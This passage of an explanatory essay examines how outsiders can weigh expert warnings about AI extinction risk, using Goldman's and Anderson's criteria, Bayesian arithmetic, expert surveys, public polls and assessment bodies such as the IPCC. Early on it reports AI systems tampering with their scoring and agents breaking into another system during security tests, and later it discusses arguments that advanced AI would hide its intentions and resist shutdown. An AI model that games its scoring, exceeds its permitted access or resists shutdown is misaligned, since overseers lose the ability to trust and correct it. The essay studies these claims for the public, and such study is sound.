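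| An AI asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis might turn the solar system into computers | 2014 | Claude helped to prove it while working with a mathematician | Not tested, since the scenario assumes far greater power |
| Systems will exploit the way people score their work | 2016 | Interest in scoring seems to have driven one of the largest incidents | Supported |
| Tests that tempt AI to be treacherous will give confusing results, and people will argue about them | 2021 | Both happened in 2025 | Correct, but too vague to count for much |

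The prediction about reward hacking has the best record. It was also the closest to what researchers had already seen, since simple game-playing programs were exploiting their scoring rules before 2016. The prediction about resources did reasonably well. Agents broke into another system to complete a task, much as Omohundro's argument predicts, but they did so during security tests, in which developers ask models to attack things. A model that goes too far in such a test does not necessarily have a general desire for power.

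Bostrom's warning that AI will look safe until it is too late is the hardest to score. Open misbehaviour by weak systems counts against it, but its defenders can answer that these systems could not plan so far ahead and that a more capable one would hide its intentions. That answer is reasonable, but it means that neither good nor bad behaviour could show the warning was wrong. The last prediction in the table, from Kokotajlo's essay, has a similar weakness, because a researcher would struggle to name a result that nobody would dispute.

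The table also has the same selection problem as Mazur's count of technology scares. Nobody listed the predicted kinds of misbehaviour in 2008 and tracked each one, and people are more likely to recall predictions that resemble something in the news. The incidents don't show how often such behaviour occurs either, because companies run very large numbers of tests and disclose the few that go badly wrong.

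A prediction could avoid these problems by naming a test and a rate in advance. For instance, a researcher could predict that the next generation of models will try to alter the scoring in at least 50 of 10,000 runs of a certain task. Someone who thinks training has fixed this fault could predict fewer than five, and the results would show within weeks whether each prediction was right.

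## How an outsider can judge AI experts

Researchers can check some predictions about AI within weeks, such as how often models will tamper with their scoring. Outsiders have no such result to show whether a future system will cause a catastrophe, so they must choose between experts who contradict one another. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asked in *Experts* how a layperson can make that choice reasonably without first becoming an expert.

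Goldman compares the layperson to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses disagree. The juror did not see the crime, but she can find out whether each witness was there and how good his eyesight is. He suggests five kinds of evidence that a layperson could use to judge experts in a similar way: the arguments they give, how many other experts agree with them, their credentials, their interests and biases, and their track records.

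Alvin Goldman thinks track records may be the most useful of his five kinds of evidence for judging experts, because claims that only experts can assess sometimes become claims that anyone can check. Only an astronomer can work out now whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see whether it happens. AI forecasters' records so far mostly concern what AI can do, not the harm it causes, so outsiders also need the other four kinds of evidence.

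### Anderson's criteria

Elizabeth Anderson is more optimistic than Goldman. In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011), she argues that anyone with an ordinary education and web access can judge whom to believe about global warming, and she proposes four checks.

The first criterion is expertise. She ranks laypeople lowest, followed by people with science degrees in distant subjects, scientists trained in the field, those who actively publish in it, and finally its leaders. The second is honesty. Warning signs include a conflict of interest, fabricated data and a habit of misrepresenting opponents. The third, which she calls epistemic responsibility, means submitting work to peer review, sharing data and answering objections. The last is consensus. Once the great majority of trustworthy and varied researchers agree, laypeople should accept their conclusion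 despite a few dissenters. Until then, laypeople should suspend judgement.

Barimah (2022), in *Second-Order Assessment of Scientific Expert Claims and Sharing Epistemic Burdens*, doubts that a high-school education prepares people to detect falsified data or find the right journals. Watson, in *Expert Authority and Objectivity*, argues that the public is not equipped to settle disputes between experts. These objections are fair, but the more basic problem is that Anderson's checks work best in an established field with its own journals and degrees, and no such field exists for AI catastrophe.

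The warnings of September 2026 do badly on her third check. They appeared on social media before any journal had reviewed them, and some of the evidence was company data that outsiders could not see. The best-known replies do little better, since most appeared in newspaper columns, magazines and books.

### Who has the relevant expertise

Hinton is at the top of Anderson's ladder of expertise for neural networks, the technology behind modern AI, but it is much less clear whether that makes him an authority on human extinction.

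The case for trusting insiders is that, like witnesses who were at the scene, they have direct knowledge. AI developers work with new models before anyone else and see failures that companies may not publish. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) adds that most of the public has a poor grasp of how AI works. It quotes Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, who told Congress in 2024 that policymakers often treated human-level AI as a pipe dream or a marketing ploy, while company engineers were seriously trying to build it. Outsiders who ignored the engineers misunderstood what the companies were doing.

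But insiders have seen only the systems that exist. In Prospect, the science writer Philip Ball argues that the industry has set the terms of the debate, and that journalists rarely examine where its claims come from. He quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who objects to "how expertise is being constructed" in news about AI. She complains that reporters believe people in the industry whether they promote AI or fear it, and put critics in a "sceptics box". She wants many other kinds of expertise to count.

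Ball also points out that AI researchers have long held a view of the mind that few people who study minds share. Hinton, for example, suspects that current AI is conscious, and hardly any cognitive scientists agree. This is a good reason not to defer to Hinton about consciousness, but it matters less for the warning, because a system could pursue a harmful goal without being conscious.

The economist Tyler Cowen made a different objection in a 2023 column, excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Who are the real AI experts?* National security specialists study how destructive acts spread through a society, he wrote, and he had not seen many of them resign to warn about AI. Their silence counts as evidence only if they had studied the question and would have spoken up if worried. Few of them can have had much time to study it by early 2023.

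Cowen argues that people mostly judge AI by their prior beliefs, since they have little else to go on. His own are that decentralised societies are fairly robust, that intelligence is not the main factor in social affairs, and that intellectuals easily talk themselves into expecting doom. Many of AI's critics start from the opposite beliefs, and he asks who could be an expert on which are more realistic. In the Mercatus Center's *AI Experts Aren’t Always Right About AI*, he compares AI researchers with the public-health experts who dominated decisions about Covid-19. Those experts were trained to put safety first, and Anthony Fauci, the best known of them in America, later said he was not an economist. Cowen concludes that designing checks on AI is a job for social and political scientists.

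Fisher and Severini reach a similar view by examining what the two sides disagree about. Much of the dispute over whether AI will transform society is about whether intelligence needs a biological body, how far ahead anyone can predict, and whether technological progress keeps accelerating. The last two are partly questions about history, but historians can also get them wrong. In 1904 the historian Henry Adams derived a law of accelerating progress from the growth of coal production, and he later predicted that the rate of progress would look like "a straight line to infinity" by 2025.

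The warning is easier to assess if we divide it into steps and ask who has relevant experience of each.

| Step | People with relevant experience | What they have not observed |
|---|---|---|
| AI becomes far more capable | AI developers and forecasters | Whether the trends continue beyond present systems |
| Capable systems pursue aims that nobody intended | Researchers who test AI models | Systems able to see through the tests |
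| Such a system defeats attempts to stop it | Computer security and military specialists | An opponent of this kind |
| Companies and governments fail to prevent it | Historians, economists and political scientists | Institutions dealing with a technology that improves this fast |

No profession covers all four steps. A developer's opinion deserves more deference on the first step than on the last, while an economist's deserves more on the last. Critics can also go beyond their expertise. Cowen's expertise covers his claim that societies adapt to upheaval, but not his claim that impressive AI will probably lack the skills to enslave people. Ball makes a technical claim when he writes that AI's real successes come from models that do one thing well, such as AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. That claim looks weaker now that Claude, a general-purpose model, has helped to prove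 the Riemann hypothesis.

### When agreement adds evidence

Goldman shows that counting how many people side with each of two experts can be very little help in choosing between them. If a guru's thousand followers believe whatever he believes, their agreement adds nothing to his word. Similarly, a rumour heard from four people is no more credible than one heard from a single person if all four got it from the same source.

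Let H be the claim that a danger is real, and let X and Y be warnings from two experts. Bayes' rule multiplies a reader's odds by

P(X and Y|H) / P(X and Y|not H) = [P(X|H) / P(X|not H)] × [P(Y|X and H) / P(Y|X and not H)]

The first bracket measures how strong one warning is as evidence on its own. The second measures how much the other warning adds, which depends on whether the second expert is more likely to agree with the first when he is right than when he is wrong. If she repeats 80% of his true claims and 80% of his false ones, the second bracket equals 1 and her agreement adds no evidence.

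Suppose again that a reader starts at 1%, or odds of 1 to 99, and hears a warning that is four times as likely if the danger is real than if it is not. Her estimate rises to about 4%. A second, fully independent warning of the same strength would raise it to about 14%, or odds of 16 to 99. Ten such warnings would make her almost certain, but ten copies of the first would leave her at about 4%. An endorsement from a colleague who has heard the first warning can fall between these cases. If the colleague would endorse the warning 60% of the time when it is true and 40% when it is false, the endorsement multiplies her odds by 1.5 and raises her estimate from about 4% to just under 6%.

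Goldman says an expert can be partly independent of her colleagues in two ways. She can reach the same conclusion by her own route, such as a separate experiment. Or she can check a colleague's reasons for flaws he hadn't considered and still find them sound. A small group of experts who work like this can deserve more trust than a larger group who copy one another.

The September warnings were not very independent of each other. Coxon and Hubinger had worked at the same company, and Hinton was responding to a BBC question about Hubinger's 10% estimate. His answer adds evidence to the extent that he would have objected to a bad estimate. He had thought about the subject for years and had disagreed with colleagues before, so his answer probably adds some evidence, but much less than if he had made his own estimate without hearing Hubinger's.

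Experts' estimates can also become dependent on one another when experts defer to their colleagues. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares report that Hinton's own independent assessment of the risk is above 50% (*But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*). An expert may reasonably give a public figure lower than his own assessment because colleagues he respects are less worried. But anyone who then averages his figure with theirs counts the colleagues' opinions twice.

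The AI forecasts in the XPT, the 2022 forecasting tournament, may not have been independent either. The tournament's background material on AI listed seven earlier estimates of the risk, and four of them were 5%. The AI specialists may have reached their median of 3% for extinction on their own, but some participants said afterwards that others had copied Carlsmith's list of steps and put in their own numbers.

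A large number of signatures can also mislead when the statement is vague. In May 2023, more than 300 AI scientists signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. People who put the risk at 1% and people who put it at 50% could both sign it. The signatures are good evidence that many researchers take the danger seriously, but they don't show how large those researchers think it is.

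### Field's survey of AI experts

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) sent a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 took part. They rated nine statements about AI, said how well they knew various technical terms, read a short text and then rated the statements again.

The respondents fell into two groups. One group saw AI as a tool that its users can control. They tended to agree that future AI will have no goals of its own, that people can always switch off a misbehaving AI, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. The other group saw advanced AI as an agent that might escape control, and expected it to develop a drive to preserve itself.

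| Statement | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
| Advanced AI will spontaneously develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% |
| AI better than the best scientists is too far away to worry about | 42% |
| Future AI will be a tool without goals or drives | 37% |
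| We can always turn off AI that behaves badly | 35% |

The first and third rows add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both. The two views are compatible, since a risk can be exaggerated and still deserve attention. Reporting only the 77% would therefore make the field sound more alarmed than it was. The fourth row is probably the most out of date, given how fast AI has advanced in mathematics since.

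Field suggests that much of the scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with AI safety research. Only 21% of respondents knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. The term refers to Omohundro's argument about why AI would seek resources and resist shutdown. Among people who knew the term "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise AI that is more capable than its supervisors, 15% thought we could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others.

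Ignorance may be the explanation, but the evidence for it is weak. About 25 people knew the second term, so 15% is only about four people. The correlation between knowing "instrumental convergence" and rejecting the claim that risks are overstated was 0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's answers. The cause could also run the other way, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about safety. The safety researchers knew somewhat less than the others about ordinary machine learning.

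The reading exercise could have helped separate these explanations. Field randomly assigned each participant one of four texts, including a case for concern by the AI researcher Stuart Russell and a news article that did not mention extinction. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people remained by that stage, about 22 per text, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect. Reading one short text also gives people much less knowledge than they would have if they knew a body of research.

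Some of the disagreement may have little to do with knowledge. According to Fisher and Severini, Hinton has said that optimists and pessimists about AI differ more in mood than in technical opinion, and has described himself as "mildly depressed". If he is right, an expert's scientific standing gives no extra weight to the part of their estimate that comes from temperament, whether they are gloomy or cheerful.

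### Whether disagreement weakens the warning

The philosopher Carissa Véliz thinks expert estimates vary so much that they are worth little. She told The Irish Times that predictions are guesses influenced by wishes, and she has written that AI predictions are "all over the place because we are clueless". Anderson's rule is similar in effect, since she advises laypeople to suspend judgement until experts agree.

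Yudkowsky and Soares argue that disagreement among AI experts about the basics should not reassure outsiders. In most fields, they write, such disagreement is a sign of safety. Physicists who were still arguing about the nature of matter were nowhere near building an atomic bomb, because nobody can build one without understanding it. AI developers, however, grow systems through training and do not need to understand how those systems work inside. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to physicists who can grow ever larger bombs while still arguing about why the bombs explode.

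This is a good reply to anyone who treats disagreement as proof of safety, but it doesn't show that the danger is large. People who understand a technology poorly would disagree about it whether it was deadly or harmless, so disagreement mainly shows that nobody knows. That counts equally against confident reassurance and the book's title, which leaves no room for doubt.

Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison with the Manhattan Project is weaker. They say that practically all its scientists would have agreed that a global thermonuclear war risked catastrophe. But that was a judgement about the effects of such a war, not its likelihood. The matching claim for AI is that it would be catastrophic if a hostile system took over the world, and LeCun could accept that while thinking a takeover very unlikely. LeCun, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for the work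 that began modern AI. Yudkowsky and Soares note that two of the three now warn about it, but three people are too few to tell us much about the views of the whole field.

Véliz doesn't fully suspend judgement either. She thinks the superforecasters' low estimates are probably closer to the truth than those of more worried groups. She may be right, but that view requires some reason to trust one set of guesses over another, because cluelessness alone would not favour the lower estimates.

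### Who takes part in surveys and tournaments

Any count of expert opinion depends on who answers. About 10% of the people Field contacted responded, and a larger 2022 survey of AI researchers had a response rate of 17%. If 77% of Field's 111 respondents thought researchers should be concerned, about 85 people held that view. Among all 1,090 people contacted, the true share could in principle be anywhere from 8%, if everyone who didn't respond disagreed, to 98%, if they all agreed. Neither extreme is likely, but an outsider can't work out the true share from the answers alone.

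Any bias in a survey about AI risk is most likely upwards, because people who already care about the risk have more reason to respond. For example, suppose 30% of researchers put the risk at 10% and the rest put it at 1%, so the median is 1%. If the worried researchers are three times as likely to respond, they make up 56% of respondents and the median becomes 10%.

Field recruited most of the safety researchers through a fellowship on AI safety, which also supported the survey. Safety researchers made up only about 9% of the sample, so even if all of them agreed, the share among the other respondents would be about 75%, close to the overall 77% who agreed. Bias among those other respondents is harder to rule out.

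The XPT's experts were more clearly unrepresentative. The organisers contacted groups that work on threats to humanity and published *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament* on the forum of effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good and has long promoted work on AI risk. About 42% of the experts had attended one of the movement's meetups, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. In the year before the tournament, 44% of the experts had spent more than 200 hours on work related to such threats, compared with 11% of the superforecasters.

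Given these figures, the experts' estimates were probably higher than a random sample of specialists would have given. The size of the effect is unknown, partly because the 42% covers experts on every subject in the tournament, not only AI. Some experts may also have attended meetups because they were already worried. Someone who studied AI, concluded that it was dangerous and looked for others who agreed would quite likely end up at one. Excluding everyone who had attended would therefore remove some informed opinions along with the biased ones.

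Dropout adds to the uncertainty. About 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters left before the end, and nobody asked them why. The experts who stayed for four months may have been unusually interested in catastrophe or unusually open to strange ideas, which would raise the estimates. But worried researchers might have left because they thought their time was better spent on safety work, which would lower the estimates.

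The superforecasters were a selected group too. They had earned the name mainly on short-range questions about politics and economics, where dramatic change is rare and forecasters often do well by predicting little change. That habit may have made their estimates for AI too low. Some participants also complained that the organisers had been lax about who counted as a superforecaster, and that many took little part in the discussion.

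Survey organisers could measure some of these biases fairly cheaply. They could choose 100 people at random from those who ignored a survey, pay them well to answer a single question, and compare their answers with those of the people who responded.

### What each side gains

Critics often say the warnings are a form of advertising, because a product that could end the world must be very powerful. Ball thinks people who promote AI and those who fear it are harder to tell apart than they seem, since both proclaim its power. The investor Marc Andreessen, whom Fisher and Severini quote, has accused some company heads of wanting regulation to protect them from new competitors. Véliz says the warnings might be partly a marketing strategy for some people.

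Companies usually have an interest in favourable conclusions about their products. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of reports funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. An unfavourable report from a company's own researchers is therefore more surprising than one from outside, and normally deserves more weight.

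The comparison with medicine only partly holds. No drug company gains from news that its drug might kill patients, but the ability that makes an AI system dangerous may also make it valuable. Even a sincere warning from the head of an AI company can therefore serve the company.

The advertising theory is less convincing for employees who leave. Coxon resigned before he spoke out, and Hinton left Google in 2023 so he could talk more freely about the danger. Leaving can bring fame as well as drawbacks, but a company that wanted publicity would be unlikely to choose someone who accused it of gambling with people's lives. Warnings also help people who want to regulate or sue the companies.

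The incentives to reassure are at least as strong as the incentives to warn. Andreessen invests in AI companies and could lose money under strict regulation, so his charge of self-interest applies to him too. Véliz compares AI executives with bankers before the 2008 financial crisis, who gambled mostly with other people's money. She adds that some executives may think their fortunes and bunkers will protect them, while the people who bear most of the risk have no say.

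Experts also have interests other than money. Goldman warns that a whole research community may exaggerate its findings to outsiders because it competes with other fields for funds. Safety researchers could do this, since their field would shrink if the danger proved imaginary. Academics who study present harms compete with them for attention. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, says in Prospect that planning for a "future fantasy" distracts from governing the technology we have. Véliz has a recent book about prediction to sell, and Yudkowsky and Soares also have a recent book to sell.

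Actions that require a sacrifice are better evidence of sincerity than statements. In September 2026 Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who run rival AI companies, both backed calls to slow down, The Irish Times reported. Their support is weak evidence of sincerity, because a company loses less from a slowdown that applies to everyone than from one it makes alone, and a general slowdown may help the leaders keep their lead. A company that gave up revenue while its rivals carried on would be more convincing. Even that would show only that its managers believed the warning, not that it was correct.

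### Following the argument

Yudkowsky and Soares advise readers to evaluate the arguments and set aside who believes what. This is hard for outsiders because it often takes specialist knowledge they lack. Goldman distinguishes two ways of learning from an expert's argument. A listener can do it directly, by judging for herself whether the premises are true and support the conclusion, or indirectly, by watching how the experts respond to each other. If one expert always has an answer to the other's evidence, and the other never does, the first probably knows more. Goldman warns that quick and polished answers are weak evidence of expertise, because people can learn to give them without knowing the subject.

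In Anderson's example, an evolution denier says that no fossils show one species changing into another. A palaeontologist describes a series of fossils in which the ancestors of whales gradually lose their hind legs. The denier repeats that there are no such fossils. A listener who knows nothing about whales can tell that he has not answered. If he had said that two of the fossils were reptiles, he would have been wrong, but he would at least have responded to the evidence.

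The dispute over AI mostly looks better than this. An outsider may not know who is right, but can see that each side answers the other's arguments. Critics say that people can switch off an AI that misbehaves, and safety researchers answer that a system with almost any goal has a reason to prevent that. One of Field's respondents objected that language models have no motives of their own, and another complained that critics wrongly assume the warnings are only about language models.

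Both sides also leave gaps in their arguments. Narayanan and Kapoor gave detailed reasons not to trust the probabilities, so Yudkowsky and Soares are unfair to say that their opponents offer little counterargument. But those reasons don't show that a capable system would be safe. Ball says that the real counterargument concerns how the industry frames the debate, which also leaves open whether AI might seek control. Narayanan and Kapoor found that the XPT's worried forecasters, for their part, said little about how powerful AI would cause a disaster.

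Watching experts argue may not resolve much for an outsider, since Karger and colleagues found that even the experts in that tournament barely changed one another's minds. One reason may be that the format was poor. Participants had to discuss 59 questions, mostly in written comments, and several said they lost interest as the months went on. A debate about a single step, such as whether a system would resist being switched off, would make it easier for outsiders to notice when someone had stopped answering.

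## How publics and governments respond to warnings

Most people will never follow a debate between AI researchers, even a well-organised one. They read about a warning in the news, pollsters ask them about it in different words, and politicians quote the polls. The claim can change at each step.

### How a number loses its conditions

Hubinger estimated a more than 10% chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade. A Reuters report, which The Straits Times published as *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, gave the same timeframe. A column in The Irish Times instead described a more than 10% chance that everyone would be dead by the next football World Cup, in 2030.

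The earlier date makes the claim much stronger. If Hubinger's 10% meant the same risk every year, the chance of extinction by the summer of 2030 would be about 4%. If the chance by then were 10% and the yearly risk stayed the same, the chance over the whole decade would be about 24%. Hubinger's figure for the next four years is probably below 4%, because he was mainly worried about later models.

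The column also attributed the forecast to a "whistleblower", a word that fits Coxon, who resigned, better than Hubinger, who kept his job. Readers who give extra credit to people who make sacrifices would therefore have given it to the wrong person. The column was partly a joke, but readers could not have known from it that the date was wrong.

Reports of poll results can also drop important qualifications. In a Politico poll that month, 17% of Americans said it was almost certain that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. Politico added these up and wrote that 63% "say AI could destroy humanity one day". Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* quoted that line. Someone who thinks there is a 5% risk might well call it moderate, and the total groups that person with people who are almost certain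 that AI will destroy humanity.

The warning no longer included a number by the time it reached Ursula von der Leyen, the head of the European Commission. She backed calls for a pause in her annual speech that September. According to Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, she argued that if the people developing the technology are clear, Europe should be too. Several heads of AI companies had called for a slowdown, but developers disagree widely about how large the danger is, and her argument did not reflect that disagreement.

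### What the polls asked

Pollsters surveyed Americans at least four times in the three weeks after Coxon's post. Public First carried out the Politico poll online, and The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports the results. The others were the Reuters/Ipsos poll, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Quinnipiac's sample size and dates come from Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity*. The best comparison from before the warnings is a Yahoo/YouGov survey (2025). The table paraphrases most of the questions.

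| Poll | Dates | Adults | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo/YouGov | 23–27 October 2025 | 1,770 | How likely is it that "AI will destroy humanity" at some point in the future? | 20% very likely, 34% somewhat likely (53% in total, after rounding) |
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 | How great is the risk that advanced AI will eventually destroy humanity? | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
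| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September 2026 | 2,051 | Do you worry that AI will act on its own to harm people? | Most do |
| Reuters/Ipsos | 17–20 September 2026 | 1,277 | Do you worry that AI companies have not done enough to prevent serious harm to society? | 73% do |
| Quinnipiac | 24–27 September 2026 | 1,202 | How concerned are you that future AI could threaten human survival? | 38% very, 35% somewhat |

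The margins of error run from 2.2 to 3.5 percentage points, but differences in wording matter far more. The figures in the first two rows, 53% in 2025 and 63% in 2026, are not directly comparable because the 2025 question was whether AI will destroy humanity and the 2026 question was how great the risk is. The strongest answers suggest no rise, since 20% chose "very likely" in 2025 and 17% chose "almost certain" in 2026, although "almost certain" is the stronger phrase.

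Eleven months before Coxon resigned, about half of Americans were already willing to call AI doom likely. Those who meant that the chance was above 50% were more pessimistic than Hubinger, although his estimate covers ten years and theirs had no deadline. If they had deferred to him completely about the next ten years, the warning might even have reassured them.

Most respondents probably didn't mean anything so exact. In the same survey, 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, and 63% thought it likely that AI would become too intellectually advanced for humans to control. At least 24% must have called both likely. The published results have no "not sure" column for these questions, so people without an opinion may have had to choose an answer anyway.

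Questions that pollsters repeated in the same words are a better guide to changes in opinion. In March, Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. In late September, after the warnings, 53% did. Reuters/Ipsos found that 39% thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August. Each poll had a margin of error of about three points, so differences of up to roughly four points, including both of these, could be chance.

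Longer-running polls also suggest that the public was already uneasy when the warnings reached it. In 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that AI would end the human race, and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. YouGov (2025) found that this concern rose again between March and June 2025. Gallup (2026) reports that the share who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026, returning to about its 2023 level.

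The warnings therefore seem to have changed general opinion of AI very little. They may have changed beliefs about extinction more, but the polls can't show whether they did, because pollsters repeated no questions about extinction across September.

The warnings may also have made people pay more attention to a danger they already accepted. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) discusses a poll of 3,008 registered voters from the start of June, in which 27% thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Only about 2% did both. In late September, 69% of Americans told Reuters/Ipsos that they had followed the news about AI companies calling for a slowdown. This doesn't show whether AI now affects their votes, which pollsters could check by asking the June question again.

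Jain's 27% is also about half of YouGov's 53%. Attitudes may have softened between the two polls, but the difference more likely comes from the question wording, the answer options and the use of registered voters.

The public also had other worries. When Quinnipiac asked which was the greater concern, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting by themselves. CBS News found the same order. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that about eight in ten Americans want the government to make it a high priority to keep AI under human control, and about as many want it to protect workers. Hubinger and Christiano warned about AI that acts against people's wishes, but a government that simply followed public concern might put misuse and jobs first.

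### Believing people one does not trust

In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 73% were concerned about the danger that several of those leaders had warned about, so at least 47% held both views.

AI scientists, as distinct from company leaders, also have a fairly poor reputation. *Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists Relatively More Negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) draws on surveys of a national panel of American adults between 2023 and 2025. Respondents rated scientists on credibility, prudence, lack of bias, willingness to correct mistakes, and benefit to society. AI scientists had the lowest overall rating, below climate scientists and scientists in general.

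The gap came from one part of the prudence score, the belief that AI science is causing unintended consequences. This largely explains how people can distrust AI scientists and still believe their warnings. Someone who thinks the scientists are careless has a reason not to trust them with the technology, and also finds it easier to believe that they are building something dangerous.

People can also doubt a speaker's motives without thinking he is lying. About half of respondents to the Politico poll thought AI leaders sincerely believed their warnings, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. In a May survey by CBS News/YouGov (2026), 78% said AI companies promote the technology to gain power and 71% said they do it to make scientific advances, so at least 49% saw both motives.

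Distrust should still weaken a warning, and Bayes' rule shows roughly how much. Suppose a listener thinks that company leaders would issue a warning 80% of the time if the danger were real and 40% of the time if it were not, because warnings bring publicity. The warning then doubles her odds that the danger is real. If she started at 10%, she ends at about 18%. If she trusted the leaders more and thought they would warn only 10% of the time when there was no real danger, she would end at about 47%. But a listener who already put the danger at 50% ends at 67% even if she distrusts them. Many Americans already called AI doom likely before the warnings, so belief in it could be widespread afterward even if people had little trust in those who gave them.

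It also doesn't require deference, since people may agree with an expert for their own reasons. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who spoke to the Associated Press for its October poll, mentioned the film *Terminator* and said people relate to it. His main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. To measure deference, a pollster could tell a random half of respondents about Hubinger's estimate and compare their answers with the other half's.

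Walter and colleagues found that ideology and choice of media predicted people's views of climate science and of science in general much better than their views of AI. Walter said AI had not become a partisan issue in the United States, "at least not yet", according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General*.

That may be changing. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that in late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. By August 2026, confidence had fallen to 44% among Democrats and risen to 56% among Republicans, while the overall figure stayed at about 46%. In the Associated Press poll, about three-quarters of Democrats but only half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. President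 Trump's support for rapid development may explain part of the shift. Support for strict regulation is still similar in both parties, at 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans.

If voters begin to judge AI warnings by party, as many already do with climate science, further evidence from researchers may do less to change their minds. In a Future of Life Institute survey (2025), American respondents preferred to have scientific bodies and regulators, rather than AI companies, make decisions about AI development. The institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI, so it has an interest in that result, but the result is consistent with Quinnipiac's finding that 86% of respondents would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed them down.

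### How assessment bodies report disagreement

Governments have long used panels of scientists to turn disputed research into advice. The best known is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Its authors do no new research. They judge how much good evidence supports a finding (limited, medium or robust) and how far the evidence and experts agree (low, medium or high), and combine the two into one of five levels of confidence, from very low to very high. Where they can put a number on a finding, they also use fixed terms for probability. "Likely" means at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90%, and "exceptionally unlikely" at most 1%.

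This lets the panel report a danger without inventing a probability for it. In 2021 it projected that if emissions were very high, the sea would likely rise by between 0.63 and 1.01 metres by 2100. It added that it could not rule out a rise approaching 2 metres, because scientists understand the ice sheets poorly, and it marked this higher figure as low confidence. Under the panel's instructions, authors should report such weakly supported findings only on matters of major concern, and should explain why they are doing so.

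On this scale, the evidence on extinction from AI would rate as limited and the agreement as low, so confidence in any estimate, whether 10% or 0.01%, would be low. Low confidence is a judgement about the evidence and doesn't mean that the event is improbable. A newspaper could easily leave out that distinction, as The Irish Times left out Hubinger's deadline. Readers misunderstand even the IPCC's plainer terms. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues found in 2009 that readers took "very likely" to mean well under 90%, even when they could look up the definition.

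AI's closest equivalent to the IPCC is the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and 96 experts contributed to the first full edition in January 2025. Unlike the IPCC, it has no fixed scale for expressing uncertainty. It said some experts thought loss of control over AI was implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it fairly improbable but serious enough to deserve attention. It also said experts broadly agreed that the AI systems of the time were not capable of causing it.

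That describes the disagreement honestly but gives a minister little help in choosing between the experts. The report calls the minister's problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may impose useless or harmful rules, and those that wait for strong evidence may act too late.

The United Nations General Assembly created its own body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025 and appointed the panel's 40 members the following February, over American opposition. They serve in a personal capacity and produce a yearly summary of existing research on AI's benefits and risks, excluding military uses. Like the IPCC, the panel is supposed to inform policy without prescribing it.

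The three bodies differ in how closely governments are involved. Government delegates approve the summary of each IPCC report line by line. This is slow and can soften the language, but it makes the findings hard for those governments to disown later. The International AI Safety Report gave its writers full control over the text, which protects their independence but commits no government to what they wrote.

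AI is also harder to assess than the climate for two practical reasons. First, AI changes quickly. The IPCC takes five to seven years to produce a full set of reports, whereas the length of task that AI agents can complete has recently doubled every few months. Bengio's team therefore publishes short updates between editions. Second, IPCC authors work mainly from published studies, but AI companies keep some evidence private, so no panel can weigh it.

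### The pause on recombinant DNA

Scientists have sometimes restricted a technology before anyone could estimate its danger. In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put genes from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Because the virus caused tumours in rodents, other scientists feared that the altered bacteria could escape and spread cancer, and Berg put off the experiment.

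In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments, including adding the DNA of tumour viruses to bacteria and giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. The letter described the dangers as potential, and no accident had occurred. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

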